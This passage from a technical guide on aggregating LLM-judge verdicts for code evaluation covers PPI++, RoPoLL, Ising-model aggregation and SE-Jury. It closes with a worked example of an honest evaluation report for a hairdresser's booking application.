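The correction with shared rates made the error much worse, and its interval was too narrow to reflect it. The judge was far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with $T + C - 1$ at 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate rates for each model removed the false precision but made the interval too wide to be useful.

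The last method, PPI++, starts with a hand-checked sample. Suppose the developer checks 40 random items and finds 34 of them sound, or 85%. The grader passed 90% of those 40 but only 85% of the rest, which suggests that the rest are slightly worse. PPI++ therefore lowers the hand-checked figure of 85% by some fraction of that five-point difference. If the grader is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate stays close to the hand-checked figure. In Fiedler's test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points.

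These were exam answers rather than programs, but Jiang and colleagues also found that judges' performance on code varied with the model that wrote it. The developer should therefore measure the graders' rates on model A's code. If $T + C - 1$ is still low, it is better to report the hand-checked sample alone.

### One broken grader

Other methods try to improve the combined grade for each item. When graders give numerical scores, the simplest method is to take the mean, which works well when their errors are small and fall on both sides of the right score. But a single failure can distort it badly. Suppose two graders give the application's readability 8 and 7 out of 10, and the grading software can't read the third grader's reply and records a 0. The mean is 5, while the median is 7.

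In the *RoPoLL* experiments, an average of 0.6% of replies were unreadable on one set of chat answers and 3.4% on another, and the smallest grader failed on 33% of one set. RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the graders' scores.

When each grader gives a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and for three yes-or-no marks it matches the majority vote. It improves on these simpler methods only when graders score several qualities at once. A broken grader might give an average program 0 out of 5 for readability and 5 for security. Either score could be reasonable on its own, but the pair is far from the other graders' pairs, so it has little influence on the geometric median.

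The researchers replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes to simulate broken judges. On one dataset, a panel of three had a typical error of 1.18 points with RoPoLL and 1.45 with the mean. With no scores replaced, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, a small increase given the protection it offers against broken judges.

With three graders, RoPoLL can withstand one broken grader but not two. It also can't help when two graders share a misunderstanding, because the third then looks like the broken one. For the booking panel, recording an unreadable reply as missing and running that grader again would solve most of the same problem.

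### Graders that err together

Shared errors need a different method. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnets influence each other. It includes each grader's own tendencies and how strongly each pair of graders tends to vote together. If $J_j$ is 1 when grader $j$ passes an item and 0 when it fails it, the log-odds that the item is sound are

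$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

An ordinary weighted vote has only the first two terms. The third adjusts for pairs of graders. If A and C often pass the same defective items, $b_{AC}$ will tend to be negative, and their passes will together count for less than the sum of their weights. On the phone-number item, a negative $b_{AC}$ would raise the estimated chance of a defect above 17%.

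The researchers tested the method with ten judges on three tasks:

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These gains are large, especially since Kohli found that smarter voting rules could not make up for the weaknesses of a panel of nine models. The method needs no known answers because it infers them from patterns in the votes. But it estimated those patterns from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, and none of the tasks involved code.

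The full model is unsuitable for the booking panel for a more basic reason, because it has 13 unknowns for three graders and their votes alone can't determine them, however many items the panel grades. Three yes-or-no marks can form only eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns provide only seven independent numbers. The developer could estimate the unknowns using items with known answers, but one application provides far too few. A practical substitute is to note which graders missed the same planted defects and treat agreement between those graders as weaker evidence.

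### Varying the method instead of the model

*SE-Jury* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built a panel for judging software by giving one model, GPT-4o mini, five ways to judge a program. The model can score the program directly, or score it and then reconsider its reasons. It can compare the program with a reference solution, or list what makes the reference correct and look for those properties. It can also write tests and predict whether the program would pass them, without running it.

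SE-Jury tries different teams of these strategies on 20 examples that people have scored. It keeps the team that matches people best and averages its scores. These are the average correlations with human scores:

| Method | Code generation: CoNaLa | Code generation: Card2Code | Program repair | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier LLM judge overall | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best single strategy | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
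| All strategies averaged | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Selected team | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The selected team was only slightly better than averaging everything, though it cost about half as much. On program repair, comparing the code with a reference did as well as the team. But that strategy was among the weakest on code summaries, with a correlation of 0.21, so the advantage of using the team is not having to guess the best strategy in advance. Even the selected team agreed poorly with individual people on summaries, with an average kappa of 0.02, compared with 0.16 between people.

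SE-Jury depends heavily on reference solutions, and the hairdresser has none. All five strategies use the same model, so an error in that model's knowledge of databases could affect every score. Twenty examples are also few for choosing among at least 15 possible teams. Using different strategies is still useful for the booking panel, where one grader could read the code, another could run the application, and a third could write tests for the developer to run.

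### What the report should contain

The choice of rule alone can change the booking application's result from 76 passes to 96. The developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the marks and report it along with the rest of the evidence:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Each grader's exact version and the date | Another version may mark differently |
| The instructions, requirements and evidence given to the graders | Readers can look for leading wording and see whether anyone ran the application |
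| Every grader's mark and reason for each item, including missing marks | Readers can apply a different rule |
| Raw agreement and kappa | Together they show how often the graders differ, allowing for their pass rates |
| True-pass and catch rates, with the number of items tested | Agreement can't show whether the graders are right |
| The builder's mark for its own work, shown separately | Readers can judge the result without it |
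| The disputed items and how somebody settled them | A test result is stronger evidence than a second vote |

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool that displays each judge's score and reasoning beside the mean or median. It also shows the spread of the scores, and a wide spread marks an item as contested.

If the report gives a corrected pass rate, it should also give the raw one, a confidence interval and the source of the grader's rates. Fiedler adds that when the grader's rates are poor, the developer should make a weaker claim rather than look for the formula that gives the best number. For items that depend on taste, He et al. recommend reporting how well a person agrees with other people on the same items.

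### A model report

For the booking application, the developer tests all 20 disputed items, the 4 that every grader failed, and a random 20 of the 76 that every grader passed. The report to the hairdresser could read:

> Model A built this application. Models A, B and C then graded it separately against 100 requirements, using identical instructions that didn't name the builder. A passed 90 requirements, B passed 85 and C passed 84. All three agreed on 80 (Fleiss' kappa 0.43). I tested the 20 disputed requirements, the 4 that all three failed, and 20 of the 76 that all three passed. I found no faults in that last group, but nobody has tested the other 56 unanimous passes. Counting those 56 as met, the application meets 91 requirements and fails 9. The most serious fault is that anyone can read customers' phone numbers, and I recommend not opening the application to customers until I have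 fixed it. In a separate trial with 20 planted defects, A caught 10, B caught 15 and C caught 11, and all three missed the same 4. The attached table lists the model versions, instructions, marks, reasons and test results.

Although the sample of 20 contained no faults, the 76 unanimous passes it was drawn from could still include as many as nine, at 95% confidence. In this example they include one, which all three graders missed and the sample left out, so the application meets 90 requirements, not 91.
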